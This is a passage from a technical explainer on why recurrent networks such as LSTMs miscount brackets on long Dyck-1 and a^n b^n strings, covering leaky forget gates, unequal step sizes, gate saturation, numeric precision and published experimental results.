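Whether a leftover causes a wrong answer depends on the decision threshold. Suppose the output layer reports depth zero when c is below 0.5 and a positive depth otherwise. (The hand-built Dyck-1 cell switches at about 0.55.) A cell whose count runs low will then make its first mistake by allowing the string to end before the brackets balance, while a cell whose count runs high will make its first mistake by not allowing the string to end when they do balance.

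A leak alone always makes the count too low on valid strings, because each opening bracket comes before its matching closing bracket and its contribution has had longer to fade. An imbalance between the step sizes for opening and closing brackets can make the count too high or too low, depending on which step is larger.

El-Naggar and colleagues' Zigzag Set is well suited to separating these errors. Each string in the set repeats j opening brackets followed by j closing brackets until it is 2,000 symbols long, with j ranging from 10 to 1,000. Every string has 1,000 pairs, and only the depth differs. The next table gives predictions for two cells on three of these strings and on the flat string `()()()...` of the same length. One cell has a leak of 0.0001 and upward and downward steps of 1. The other has no leak, an upward step of 1 and a downward step of 1.0009. The threshold is 0.5.

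| String | Leak: leftover | Leak: first wrong position | Imbalance: leftover | Imbalance: first wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat, j = 1 | −0.09 | none | −0.90 | 1,113 |
| zigzag, j = 10 | −0.91 | 1,059 | −0.90 | 1,119 |
| zigzag, j = 100 | −9.06 | 199 | −0.90 | 1,199 |
| deep, j = 1,000 | −90.6 | 1,909 | −0.90 | 1,999 |

With j = 10, the two cells finish at almost the same value and fail within 60 symbols of each other, so this string alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Across the four strings, the leaky cell's leftover value grows a thousandfold, while the other cell's stays the same.

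The position of the first failure is a poor measure of how badly the leaky cell counts. The cell first fails at position 199 when j is 100 and at position 1,909 when j is 1,000, although its count is much worse on the deeper string. It fails later there because the count doesn't get near zero until the end of the string. The number of brackets still open at the first failure is a better measure, and it is 1 for j = 100 and 91 for j = 1,000. For j = 500, the leaky cell should first fail at position 976, with 24 brackets still open.

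On a long enough zigzag, the leak's error stops growing and settles near −j/2, where the cell's value is below zero as often as above it and the losses cancel. On the flat string, the error settles near −0.5. This leaves c just above 0.5 after each opening bracket, so the cell narrowly avoids failing, however long the string is. With the hand-built cell's threshold of 0.55, it would fail after about 23,000 symbols. The prediction that a leaky cell doesn't fail on flat strings therefore depends on the output layer as well as the cell.

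A third kind of error arises because the gates read h, which makes the step size vary when c is near zero. The earlier cell with an input gate of σ(2 + h) and no leak ended at −0.07 after one rise and fall, whether it had gone to depth 5 or 50. On flat strings such as `()()()`, it starts each new pair from a lower value than the last. After the seventh opening bracket, at position 13, c is only 0.43 and the cell wrongly allows the string to end. This cell handles deep strings well and flat strings very badly, the reverse of the leaky cell.

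| Source of error | What makes it grow | Hardest strings of a given length | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | depth, summed over the string | deep | allows the end too early |
| Step imbalance | number of pairs | all about equally hard | early if the downward step is larger, otherwise misses the end |
| Uneven steps near zero | number of returns to zero | flat | too early in the example above |

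### Errors that cancel

A trained cell can have both a leak and an imbalance, and their effects may partly cancel. With a leak of 0.0001 and an upward step 0.0025 larger than the downward one, the two effects cancel for a^n b^n at n = 25. At n = 100 the leftover is about −0.74, enough to cause an error. In general, an imbalance of k times the leak cancels the leak's effect on strings whose average depth is k/2. A network tested only on strings of similar depth could therefore score perfectly without an accurate counter.

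No choice of steps cancels a leak on every string. El-Naggar and colleagues proved this in 2023 for a single linear cell, which multiplies its old value by a weight U, then adds a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. They asked when such a cell ends at exactly zero if and only if the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The proof that U must be 1 needs only a few very short strings:

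- `()` ends at zero only if b = −U·a. A leaky cell can satisfy this by using a slightly smaller downward step.
- `(())` and `()()` must both end at zero too. Setting their final values equal gives b − a = U·(b − a), so either U = 1 or a = b.
- If a = b, then `()` requires U = −1. But with U = −1 the string `((` would also end at zero, although it isn't balanced.

That leaves only U = 1 and b = −a, and the paper shows that these conditions are also sufficient. Both four-symbol strings, `()()` and `(())`, are needed. For example, a cell with a leak of 0.0001, an upward step of 1 and a downward step of 0.9999 returns to zero after every pair in `()()`, but ends at about −0.0002 on `(())`.

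This result also qualifies a remark in their 2022 paper that symbol order plays no role in a linear model. The remark is true only when the recurrent weight is exactly 1. A linear cell with a leak can end at different values on two strings that have the same brackets in a different order.

The theorem requires exact zeros, but a real network with a threshold can tolerate a leak as long as the leftover stays small at the string lengths of interest.

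### How saturated the gates must be

If x is the weighted sum feeding the forget gate, the leak is 1/(1 + e^x), or about e^(−x) once x is large. Keeping the error on a^n b^n below half a count requires a leak smaller than 1/(2n²), so

```
x > 2·ln n + ln 2     (ln 2 is about 0.7)
```

The requirements on the other gates are weaker, because their errors grow with n instead of n². A slightly unsaturated input gate does no harm if it has the same value for both brackets. In the worst case, it is fully open for one bracket and not quite open for the other, and its sum must then exceed ln(2n). The same reasoning gives a threshold of half of ln(4n) for the candidate.

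| Part of the cell | Sum needed for n = 50 | Sum needed for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Input gate, worst case | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Candidate, worst case | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Counting also requires a forget gate much closer to 1 than the usual advice about memory suggests. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, recommend a starting bias of about ln T for a unit that should remember for around T steps, which makes the leak about 1/T. If T is set to 100, the length of a^50 b^50, the leak is 0.01 and the leftover is −15.6. Counting a^n b^n to within half a unit requires a memory of 2n² steps, which is 5,000 for n = 50 and 2 million for n = 1,000.

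Keeping a count takes much more memory than remembering whether a particular symbol appeared, because every unit of the count can fade and the total error has to stay below half a unit. A network that only has to remember the symbol can lose most of the signal and still answer correctly.

Tallec and Ollivier's scheme also sets the input gate's bias to minus the forget gate's, so the input gate starts near 1/T. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this reproduces the GRU's arrangement when the hidden state is zero, since the two gates then add to 1. An LSTM that kept these values with T = 100 would count in steps of at most 0.01, towards a ceiling of 1. Tallec and Ollivier intend them only as starting values, but training would have to move both gates far from them to produce a good counter.

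Older advice was to start the forget gate's bias at 1 or 2. If a bias of 2 were the gate's whole input, the leak would be 0.12. A cell with steps of 1 would then get a^2 b^2 right but a^3 b^3 wrong.

At the other extreme, rounding removes the leak completely once x exceeds about 17.3, where the gate is within 2^(−25) of 1. The exact point depends on the software. A program that calculates the gate as 1/(1 + e^(−x)) returns 1 once x reaches about 16.6, because the denominator rounds to 1 first. Dave and colleagues give a rougher saturation point of 15.9, the logarithm of 1 divided by the machine's precision.

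The 127 in the hand-built cells is far larger than rounding requires. Lan and colleagues chose it by experiment and preferred it to 128 because it takes fewer bits to write down, which mattered for their measure of network size.

Rounding also means that a gate can't get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest possible leak is about 0.00000006, which produces an error of half a count near n = 2,900. A cell with equal steps of 1 that counts correctly well beyond that must therefore have a forget gate of exactly 1. The corresponding limits for the three common formats are:

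| Number format | Last whole number before gaps begin | Gate rounds to 1 above | Smallest leak otherwise | Largest n with that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,048 | 8.3 | 0.0005 | about 32 |
| 32-bit | 16,777,216 | 17.3 | 0.00000006 | about 2,900 |
| 64-bit | about 9 × 10^15 | 37.4 | about 10^(−16) | about 67 million |

Lower precision thus makes an exact forget gate easier to reach, but also lowers the highest count the cell can hold. The values in the last column are upper limits, because rounding the product of the gate and the count can increase the loss at each step.

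### Do the two accounts disagree?

Taken literally, the counter account predicts no failures at any length that anyone is likely to test. Weiss and colleagues hold a looser version. They say a network can learn the essence of the counting solution but implement it imprecisely. The cell in their example, with steps of 0.99 up and 0.98 down, gains 0.01 per pair and is off by half a count at n = 50. A program can describe this kind of error easily:

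```
on "("     Count = Count + 1
on ")"     Count = Count - 1.0009
```

This program makes all the predictions in the imbalance columns above without using fixed points or time constants. If the steps instead varied randomly by around 0.01 each, the error after 2,000 symbols would typically be about 0.45 in either direction, whatever the depth. But a trained LSTM is normally deterministic, so it should fail at the same place every time it reads the same string, and any apparent noise could come only from differences between strings.

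A program can also roughly imitate uneven steps near zero. In the general counter machine that El-Naggar and colleagues take from Merrill's work, the update can depend on whether the counter is at zero. If fractional steps are allowed, the program could add 0.88 when Count is zero and 0.95 otherwise.

The leak is harder to accommodate. It makes the change at each step depend on how large the count is, and a counter machine can't read that. Someone could of course write

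```
on "("     Count = 0.9999·Count + 1
```

but this is just the integrator's update in program notation. Grant and colleagues do not distinguish between programs with the same causal behaviour, and on that view the choice of notation settles nothing. The two accounts disagree about long strings only if the counter account insists that each symbol changes the count by an amount that doesn't depend on its size.

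An intervention can test directly for a leak by adding 10 to the cell state partway through a long string, adjusting h to match, and running the network on another 1,000 symbols. If the steps are fixed, the cell state should still be 10 higher than in an unaltered run. With a leak of 0.0001 per symbol, it should be about 9.05 higher. The result doesn't depend on the output threshold, and a constant step imbalance cancels out because it affects both runs equally. The cell state should stay well away from zero in both runs, so that changes in h don't alter the gates.

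Some results would count clearly against one description or another:

- A failure at any depth far below 16,777,216 would rule out the exact counter in 32-bit arithmetic.
- If deep strings left a much larger error than flat ones with the same number of pairs, and an added amount faded with time, a program with fixed steps would be wrong even if its steps were allowed to be unequal.
- If the error depended only on the number of pairs and an added amount never faded, the leak would be the wrong explanation.

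None of these patterns would refute the integrator account as a whole, because an integrator can produce any of them with the right leak and step sizes. With no leak and equal steps, it is an exact counter. To make a prediction that could turn out to be false, a researcher has to measure the leak and the steps first and then calculate where the network should fail.

If a cell's gates depend only on the current symbol, three very short strings are enough to measure its update. The cell state is u after `(`, f·u + u after `((`, and f·u − d after `()`. With u = 1, a leak of 0.0001 changes the second value from 2 to 1.9999, which is easy to see in 32-bit arithmetic. If the gates also read h, the researcher has to repeat the measurements at several depths, including zero, and run the measured update forward symbol by symbol. The calculation should then give the position of the first failure on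 a 2,000-symbol string before the network reads it.

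## How do trained LSTMs fail on long strings?

Trained LSTMs usually count correctly on strings somewhat longer than those they were trained on, then start to miscount as the strings get longer. The direction of the error differs between studies, and in one large set of experiments many of the networks may never have learned to count.

### A count that runs high

The ten-unit LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n, with n up to 100, classified strings correctly up to n = 256. For longer strings, it rejected a^n b^n and accepted a^n b^(n+1), until the error grew beyond one b. Accepting one b late means that the network's count was too high. A leak makes the count too low, so it can't be the main cause here. The result fits an upward step that is larger than the downward step.

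Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that adds 0.99 and subtracts 0.98. Its error is in the right direction, but the count would already be half a step too high at n = 50. For the error to reach half a step only at n = 256, it has to grow by about 0.002 of a step per pair, a fifth of the rate in the example. If that rate stayed constant, the network would accept one extra b until about n = 770 and two extra b's after that. Weiss and colleagues don't give the later values of n at which the number of extra b's changes, which would have shown whether the error grew in proportion to n.

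A compensating imbalance was probably not masking a large leak either, because beyond the training range the leak would have outweighed the imbalance and made the count too low.

For n between 98 and 198, the GRU trained on the same task accepted the valid string but also strings with one or two extra b's. Its count had become too coarse to separate neighbouring values, whereas the LSTM's count had shifted.

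The LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50 was reliable up to n = 100. Between n = 100 and n = 120, it accepted both the valid string and a^n b^(n+1) c^n, and above n = 120 it accepted only the invalid one. If the network accepts a range of counter values centred on zero, these two switching points imply an imbalance of about 0.0045 of a step per pair, roughly twice that of the first network. This estimate assumes that the counter comparing a's with b's caused the error. If the second counter compared b's with c's, it must have drifted the other way, because the extra b raises that count.

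This failure barely shows in the accuracy figures. The LSTM scored 98.6% on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 150, well past the point where it started rejecting every valid string. Each test string had three run lengths that varied independently by up to two symbols either way. If every offset was equally likely, only one string in 25 was valid, and a program that rejected everything would have scored 96%. If the LSTM misclassified exactly the strings that Weiss and colleagues describe, it would get about 1.9% of the test set wrong, close to its actual error rate of 1.4%. By the same reasoning, the GRU, at 86.9%, did worse than a program that rejected everything.

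### A count that runs low

El-Naggar and colleagues trained ten one-cell LSTMs on Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, using next-symbol prediction. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, even the worst of the ten got 99.8% right. On 100 strings of 1,000 symbols each, none of them got any right. For comparison, the researchers also trained one-cell GRUs and one-cell ReLU networks. A ReLU unit adds the weighted symbol to its weighted old state and replaces any negative result with zero.

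| Network | Strings of 52–100 symbols right | Mean first failure at 1,000 symbols | Earliest network's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 916.8 | 802.4 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 871.7 | 543.1 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 472.5 | 434.7 |

A cell whose count is off by several brackets can keep answering correctly until the string returns to near depth zero. The LSTMs may therefore have miscounted before the 917th symbol, and the mean of 916.8 depends on the shape of the test strings as well as the accuracy of the count.

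The ReLU row makes that design look better than it is, because El-Naggar and colleagues trained 30 ReLU networks and kept the best ten. Many of the others never learned the task. Still, the only network of any kind that got any of the 1,000-symbol strings right was a ReLU network, which got 4% of them right. The researchers point out that a ReLU unit with the right weights can count exactly without saturated gates, and a training run may occasionally come close to those weights by luck. They briefly inspected their LSTMs and found few with any saturation.

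To see how the networks failed, they ran the zigzag strings through 60 networks of each type, saved at six stages of the ten training runs. The LSTMs and GRUs did better on the shallower strings, those with smaller j. At j = 500, where the depth first returns to zero at position 1,000, the three designs failed in different places:

- Most LSTMs failed a short distance before position 1,000. Their count reached zero too early.
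- Most ReLU networks failed at position 1,000 itself. Their count was still too high when the brackets balanced. Some failed earlier.
- The GRUs failed soon after position 500, when the closing brackets began. A GRU near its ceiling loses far more on a closing bracket than it gained on the last few opening ones.

A count can run low because it leaks or because the downward step is too large. El-Naggar and colleagues describe the LSTMs' decrements as consistently greater than their increments, which is true in both cases because a leak takes something away on every step. The better results on shallow strings favour the leak, since an imbalance between the steps would have done equal damage at every depth, and uneven steps near zero would have made shallow strings the hardest.

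How far from position 1,000 an LSTM fails can help distinguish a constant imbalance from a leak, though the paper doesn't use it this way. If a cell has only a constant imbalance and survives a balanced string of 100 symbols, its error is at most 0.01 per pair, because a larger error would exceed half a count after 50 pairs. After 500 pairs, its count would be off by at most about 5. A cell with a leak of 0.0002 also survives a^50 b^50, just barely, but on a^500 b^500 it would fail with 46 brackets still open. So if a fully trained LSTM fails more than five or six brackets early, a constant imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The published histogram can't be used to check this because it mixes fully trained networks with ones saved after a single pass through the data.

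The LSTMs in the two studies therefore drifted in opposite directions. An integrator with a small leak and slightly unequal steps could drift either way, but a program with fixed steps fits only the first study well. The training strings may explain part of the difference. With a leak of 0.0001, the count after a^100 b^100 would be a whole unit too low, so training on such strings would tend to remove the leak. The Dyck-1 strings were never deeper than 25, and at that depth the same leak would lower the count by only 0.06. The studies also differed in the number of units, the kind of feedback and the training algorithm, which could also contribute.

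### Scores that need no count

Dave and colleagues, who trained whole-string classifiers on up to 40 symbols and tested them on 41 to 500, ran each condition ten times. They compared fully trained LSTMs with untrained recurrent layers, for which they trained only the final classifier. On a^n b^n c^n, the networks had six units and these accuracies:

| Invalid strings | Trained LSTM, mean | Trained LSTM, best run | Untrained layer, mean | Untrained layer, best run |
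|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.28% | 99.92% | 93.14% | 96.13% |
| Edited valid strings | 90.17% | 98.13% | 78.60% | 81.09% |
| Near misses | 74.35% | 87.49% | 74.48% | 75.64% |

On near misses, the average trained LSTM did no better than an untrained layer, which had learned nothing about sequences. But the trained LSTMs' scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 13 points compared with less than 1 point for the untrained layers. Eight networks scoring near 80% and two at chance would produce about the same mean and spread. Training did help some of the networks, since the best one beat every untrained layer by 12 points.

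Surprisingly, an untrained layer can get 74% on near misses. Dave and colleagues repeated the experiment on a^n b^n c^n d^n with starting weights no larger than 0.1, and the untrained layer again scored 74.4%. With weights that small, every forget gate is close to 0.5, so the cell loses nearly half its contents at each step. The last 25 symbols of a 100-symbol string are d's. By the end of that run, less than a millionth of the cell's earlier contents is left, so the layer can't have been comparing the lengths of the runs.

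The likely explanation is that many of the invalid strings could be recognised from their last few symbols, for example because they ended in the wrong letter. If half the test strings were valid and half of the invalid ones were recognisable like this, a network that kept no count could score 75%. The baseline for the near-miss test would then be 75%, and the best LSTM, at 87%, would have caught about half of the invalid strings that required counting.

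Two other results in the paper support this reading. First, accuracy stayed steady from length 41 to length 500. A slowly drifting counter would have got worse with length, whereas a cue at the end of the string works equally well at any length. Second, with edited strings as the invalid examples, LSTMs averaged 82.9% on Dyck-1 and 87.4% on Dyck-2. Dyck-1 needs one counter and Dyck-2 needs a stack, so the order would be hard to explain if the scores measured counting. (The Dyck-2 networks had four units and the Dyck-1 networks two, which may also have helped.)

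Drift explains the failures that Weiss and colleagues and El-Naggar and colleagues saw, but it is a poor explanation for most of the failures of Dave and colleagues' networks. Many of those networks had probably not learned a good count that could drift. In the Dyck-1 network whose states Dave and colleagues plotted, the cell state collapsed at the first closing bracket.

### Can the output layer read the count?

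Dave and colleagues propose a second fault, in the saturated hidden state h that the classifier reads. They argue that after enough a's and b's, one more b changes h by less than the classifier's precision, so the network can no longer distinguish a valid string from a nearly valid one, even if the cell state is correct.

Tanh is nearly flat when the cell state c is far from zero, so changes in c there barely affect the hidden state h. But it is steepest at zero, where the network has to decide whether the a's and b's match. Take a cell that adds exactly 1 for each a and subtracts exactly 1 for each b. After 60 a's and 50 b's, c is 10, and another b changes h by less than a ten-millionth. This does no harm, because the correct answer is "incomplete" either way. After 60 a's and 60 b's, c is 0, and another b changes h from 0 to −0.76. The same holds after 6,000 of each, because c depends only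 on the difference between the two totals.

Saturation becomes a problem once the cell state has drifted. The next table shows how easily the output layer could separate a^n b^n from a^n b^(n+1) if the valid string left the cell state at various nonzero values.

| Value left after a^n b^n | h after a^n b^n | h after one more b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | −0.462 | 0.924 |
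| 2 | 0.964 | 0.762 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.9993 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | less than 0.0000001 |

A drift of 5 therefore makes the output layer give the wrong answer for a balanced string, and even a retrained output layer would struggle to recover the right one from h. But the drift is the primary problem. Saturation isn't a problem in itself, because Weiss and colleagues' LSTM still distinguished a^n b^n from a^n b^(n+1) beyond n = 256, although it accepted a^n b^(n+1) instead of a^n b^n.

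The output layer has a separate problem, unrelated to string length. A classifier for a^n b^n has to reject strings with too many b's and strings with too few, so it must accept h near 0 and reject both −0.76 and 0.76. A single weighted sum of one hidden value can't do that because it can only split the range at one point. Two counter units can, if one runs half a step above the true count and the other half a step below. The difference between their hidden values is 0.92 when the count is 0 and 0.44 when it is 1 or −1, so a threshold of 0.7 works. For a^n b^n c^n, which requires two comparisons, this scheme would take four of the six units in Dave and colleagues' networks. Next-symbol prediction on valid strings doesn't have this problem because the count never goes below zero.

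Recording both c and h at the end of each string makes the two faults easy to tell apart. If the cell has drifted, its value after valid strings will change with n. If the readout is at fault, c will separate valid strings from near misses but h won't, and a new classifier that receives c directly should restore accuracy. Access to c would not help much in the collapsed Dyck-1 network, because the cell itself had already lost the count.

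### Newer tests, up to 2026

The benchmark by Butoi and colleagues includes the Majority task, in which a string of 0s and 1s is valid if it has more 1s than 0s. A network can decide this by tracking only the difference between the two counts. Butoi and colleagues trained five-layer LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The LSTMs averaged 95% accuracy, and the best of 40 runs, chosen with the help of validation strings of up to 80 symbols, scored 100% after rounding. Simple recurrent networks averaged 90%, with a best score of 95%.

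This is the best recent result for a plain LSTM on a counting language, but Majority can usually be solved with a slightly inaccurate count. In a random string of 500 digits, the two totals typically differ by about 18, so a count that is wrong by 2 or 3 rarely changes the answer. The hard cases are the invalid strings that Butoi and colleagues made by editing valid ones, because a few edits can make a majority string invalid only if its totals were already nearly equal.

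In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) had networks output the count after every symbol, which a single saturated unit could not support. Their LSTMs trained on runs of up to 50 items and succeeded on runs of 51 to 100. There were no invalid strings. The test was also easier than those lengths suggest, because some training sequences started from a given number, such as 45, and counted on, to teach the networks the number words up to 100. A network could therefore learn to add one to any number up to 99 without ever seeing more than 50 items in a row. The test runs were longer than any in training, but the numbers the network had to hold were no larger. Because the count never went down, the test also could not reveal a difference between upward and downward steps.

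Saturation of the hidden state h is a more plausible explanation for the results in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) tested several network designs on versions of Dyck-1 with a maximum depth, where any string that exceeds the limit is invalid. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500. A network for this task must compare the depth with the limit as well as with zero. The last column shows how much h changes when the depth goes from the limit to one bracket above it, in a cell with steps of 1.

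| Maximum depth | LSTM | Simple recurrent network | Change in h at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 0.004 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 0.00001 |
| 8 | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.0000002 |
| 12 | 82.1% | 92.7% | none in 32-bit arithmetic |

The LSTM's accuracy falls off at about the depth where a unit-step counter becomes unreadable (last column). This suggests that the unreadable counter causes the drop, but doesn't prove it. An LSTM could keep the depth limit readable by counting in steps of 0.1, and training strings of at most 40 symbols contain few examples of depth 12 or 13, which may be part of the cause. Pert and colleagues found that longer training strings generally helped both their own design and the simple recurrent network. A simple recurrent network can't count without limit, but with a maximum depth it only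 has to learn a fixed set of states, and it did better than the LSTM at depths 8 and 12. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) used 30 bracket types with a maximum depth of 5. After each symbol, the network had to identify the bracket that should close next. They trained the networks on random strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings that open one bracket and repeat a short pair inside it, as in `[()()()()`. The accuracy of the LSTM and the other standard designs dropped soon after length 40. These strings never go deeper than 2, so a leak would hardly affect the network's record of depth. But it would slowly erase the record of which bracket was opened first, which the network needs every time an inner pair closes. The test used only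 valid strings, so it didn't measure whether the networks could detect errors.

*On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, including Hochreiter, 2026) reports that the xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, solves artificial counting tasks on strings well beyond its training length. The xLSTM combines recurrent layers with layers that store a whole matrix of numbers, so this result doesn't show that a plain LSTM can do the same.

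## Why does training rarely find an exact counter?

The weights of an exact one-cell counter are easy to write down, but training did not produce them in the LSTMs used in the long-string tests. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training strings. In an LSTM, exactness hardly affects the loss, and the weights that control exactness have very little influence when the gates are nearly saturated. Either condition is enough to make gradient descent stop short of an exact counter.

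### Short strings hardly penalise a leak

With a leak of 0.0001, the hand-built Dyck-1 cell has a cell state of 0.938 instead of 1 after reading 25 opening brackets and 24 closing ones. Its output for "closing bracket allowed", σ(20h − 10), is then 0.991 instead of 0.995. This raises the usual loss, cross-entropy, from 0.005 to 0.009 at that step, since cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. After the 25th closing bracket, the leak slightly lowers the loss, because a cell state below zero gives a more confident "not allowed".

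The leak therefore worsens the result by about 0.004 on one symbol in fifty. Training can make up for this more easily by adjusting another weight than by removing the leak. If the output weight goes from 20 to 21, the leaky cell's output after the 49th symbol becomes 0.996, which is better than the exact cell's output with a weight of 20.

Most training strings are also much shallower than this one. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) reports an average depth of 4.1 for its Dyck-1 training strings of up to 50 symbols, and 27.2 for its test strings of 1,000 symbols. At those depths, a leak of 0.0001 makes the final count about 0.02 too low after 50 symbols and about 2.7 too low after 1,000.

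### Gradients vanish as the gate saturates

If x is the sum feeding the forget gate, the gradient of the gate with respect to x is σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)). When the gate is nearly saturated, σ(x) is close to 1, so the gradient almost equals the leak, 1 − σ(x).

| Sum x | Leak | Gradient of the gate | Largest n counted to within half a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | about 105 |
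| 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | about 1,280 |

As the forget gate's input rises from 5 to 15, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. In *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022) analyzed how this affects training in a simplified problem, where a single forget gate has to hold a value unchanged for a fixed number of time steps. They proved that under plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate, the leak shrinks only in inverse proportion to training time, even though the loss is lowest when retention is perfect.

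The leak that a^n b^n can tolerate shrinks as 1/n². At Ohno and colleagues' rate, counting twice as far takes four times as much training, and going from n = 50 to n = 1,000 takes 400 times as much. The leak shrinks faster in their problem than it would with a squared error, because the slope of their loss stays the same however small the error gets. With a squared error, the slope shrinks with the error, so the leak falls as 1 over the square root of training time, and counting twice as far takes sixteen times as much training.

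Surprisingly, Ohno and colleagues found that a gate function that saturates faster is easier to train. Its gradient vanishes sooner, but x doesn't have to move as far to saturate the gate. Their "fast gate" learned to hold information for thousands of steps, roughly what counting to n = 50 requires.

Vanishing gradients can't be the whole explanation, though. El-Naggar et al. and Lan et al. both trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Every gradient that reaches x is multiplied by the same small factor, so Adam largely cancels that factor. Whether the leak shrinks then depends on whether the gradients from the training strings consistently favour a smaller one, and they barely do once the output layer has adjusted.

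*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear networks without gates that learn to sum random noise. The target sum fades at a chosen rate, or leak. Starting from small weights, gradient descent pulls one eigenvalue away from the rest. The loss stays on a plateau for a long time, then drops quickly as the network's leak reaches the target's. In a simplified version where only the leak can change, the network's leak reaches zero in a finite time as the target's leak goes to zero. The theory assumes an endless signal, on which any mismatch in the leak raises the loss considerably, whereas strings of 50 brackets require only a small leak.

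### Weight penalties pull the other way

Researchers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, to discourage a network from memorising its training data. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, each multiplied by a strength λ. Both penalties discourage saturation, which requires large sums and therefore large weights.

Suppose the loss on a^25 b^25 is simply the size of the leftover count, about 625·e^(−x), and we add an L2 penalty on x with λ = 0.1. The total is lowest where

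```
625·e^(-x) = 0.2·x,    so x is about 6.2
```

At that point the leak is 0.002 and the count after a^25 b^25 is about 1.2 too low. The cell now counts correctly only up to about n = 15, so the penalty causes errors on strings inside the training range.

### Lower loss helps, but longer training doesn't get there

In a 2022 study of one-cell networks, El-Naggar and colleagues tested whether the loss on short strings predicts failure on long ones. They used the same 60 LSTMs as for the zigzag strings, saved after between 1 and 25 passes through the data. They compared each network's loss on validation strings (held-out strings of the training lengths) with its first point of failure on strings of 1,000 symbols. Networks with a lower loss tended to fail later, and the logarithm of the loss accounted for about half the variation (R² = 0.511). For ReLU networks, the R² was only 0.094.

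Part of the LSTM correlation must come from including networks after a single training pass, which presumably had a high loss and failed early. Many LSTMs with a low loss still failed 20–25% before the end of the string. The point of failure is related to the logarithm of the loss, so delaying it by the same amount again requires dividing the loss by the same factor again, while the loss falls more and more slowly as training continues.

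Training usually converged within 20 passes. Extending some runs to 100 passes brought no additional benefit and still produced no LSTM that recognised a 1,000-symbol string. The researchers concluded that saturation seemed unlikely within common training ranges.

### Exact weights that training abandons

For simpler cells, researchers can state exactly which weights count. A one-unit ReLU cell has the same recurrent weight U and bracket steps a and b as the linear cell, but replaces negative results with zero. El-Naggar and colleagues proved that it counts exactly if and only if

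```
a > 0,    b = -a,    U = 1
```

Counting here means that a surplus closing bracket leaves the cell at zero. The linear cell has the same requirements, except that *a* only has to be nonzero.

The proof for the linear cell needs only strings of up to four brackets to force U to be 1. The proof for the ReLU cell needs strings of unlimited length, because the cell sets small negative errors to zero. On every string of up to 200 brackets, a ReLU cell with U = 0.9999 and steps of 1 gives a positive value whenever a bracket is open and zero otherwise. This matters for training because no test of right and wrong answers on 50-symbol strings could distinguish this cell from an exact counter.

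Exact and inexact counters have different losses, but the exact counter's loss isn't the lowest. Across combinations of U between 0.9995 and 1.0005 and a between 0.98 and 1.02, failures came latest at the exact weights, while squared error and cross-entropy were both lowest elsewhere. Ten networks that started with the exact weights moved away from them when trained on squared error. They ended up getting 1.2% of the 1,000-symbol strings right, with an average first failure at position 905. Of 35 networks with random starting weights, 12 converged, and those averaged 0.4% of strings right and a first failure at position 846. Among the best of these randomly started networks, U tended to end slightly above 1, so the count slowly inflated instead of leaking.

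A likely reason is the sigmoid in the output layer. It never quite reaches 0 or 1, so even a network with perfect answers has some loss left, and gradient descent can lower it by changing the weights that do the counting. A smaller experiment supports this. *Experiments in Learning Dyck-1 Languages with Recurrent Neural Networks* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) trained linear cells on strings of 8 symbols to detect a surplus of opening brackets. Cells that started with exact counting weights and trained with a sigmoid and cross-entropy scored 93.3% on 50-symbol strings, about the same as cells that started from random weights (92.7%). With squared error and an output clipped to the range from 0 to 1 instead, the exact cells kept their weights and scored 100%.

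The clipped output made learning from scratch less reliable. Randomly started cells averaged 90% on their own training strings, with a range from 50% to 100%. Eight successes and two runs stuck at chance would produce that average, so the clipped loss may well have led to good counters in most runs, although the researchers stress that it hinders learning. On full Dyck-1 recognition with a small ReLU network, random starts failed under both losses, scoring around 55% on the training strings.

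Longer training strings help. In their 2023 paper on the linear cell, El-Naggar and colleagues trained on strings of 2, 4 or 8 symbols, and accuracy on 50-symbol strings rose from 69.0% to 89.3% to 92.7%. The weights also moved closer to the exact conditions but never met them. In this task, the downward step tended to be too large. An exact counter would leave balanced strings on the boundary between the two classes, "above zero" and "zero or below". A larger downward step moves them away from that boundary, which should reduce the loss.

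### An exact LSTM against 3,360 trained ones

Lan and colleagues made the corresponding comparison for LSTMs, using their hand-built three-unit network for a^n b^n. They trained networks of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties and the rules for stopping early. Each network predicted the probability of the next symbol.

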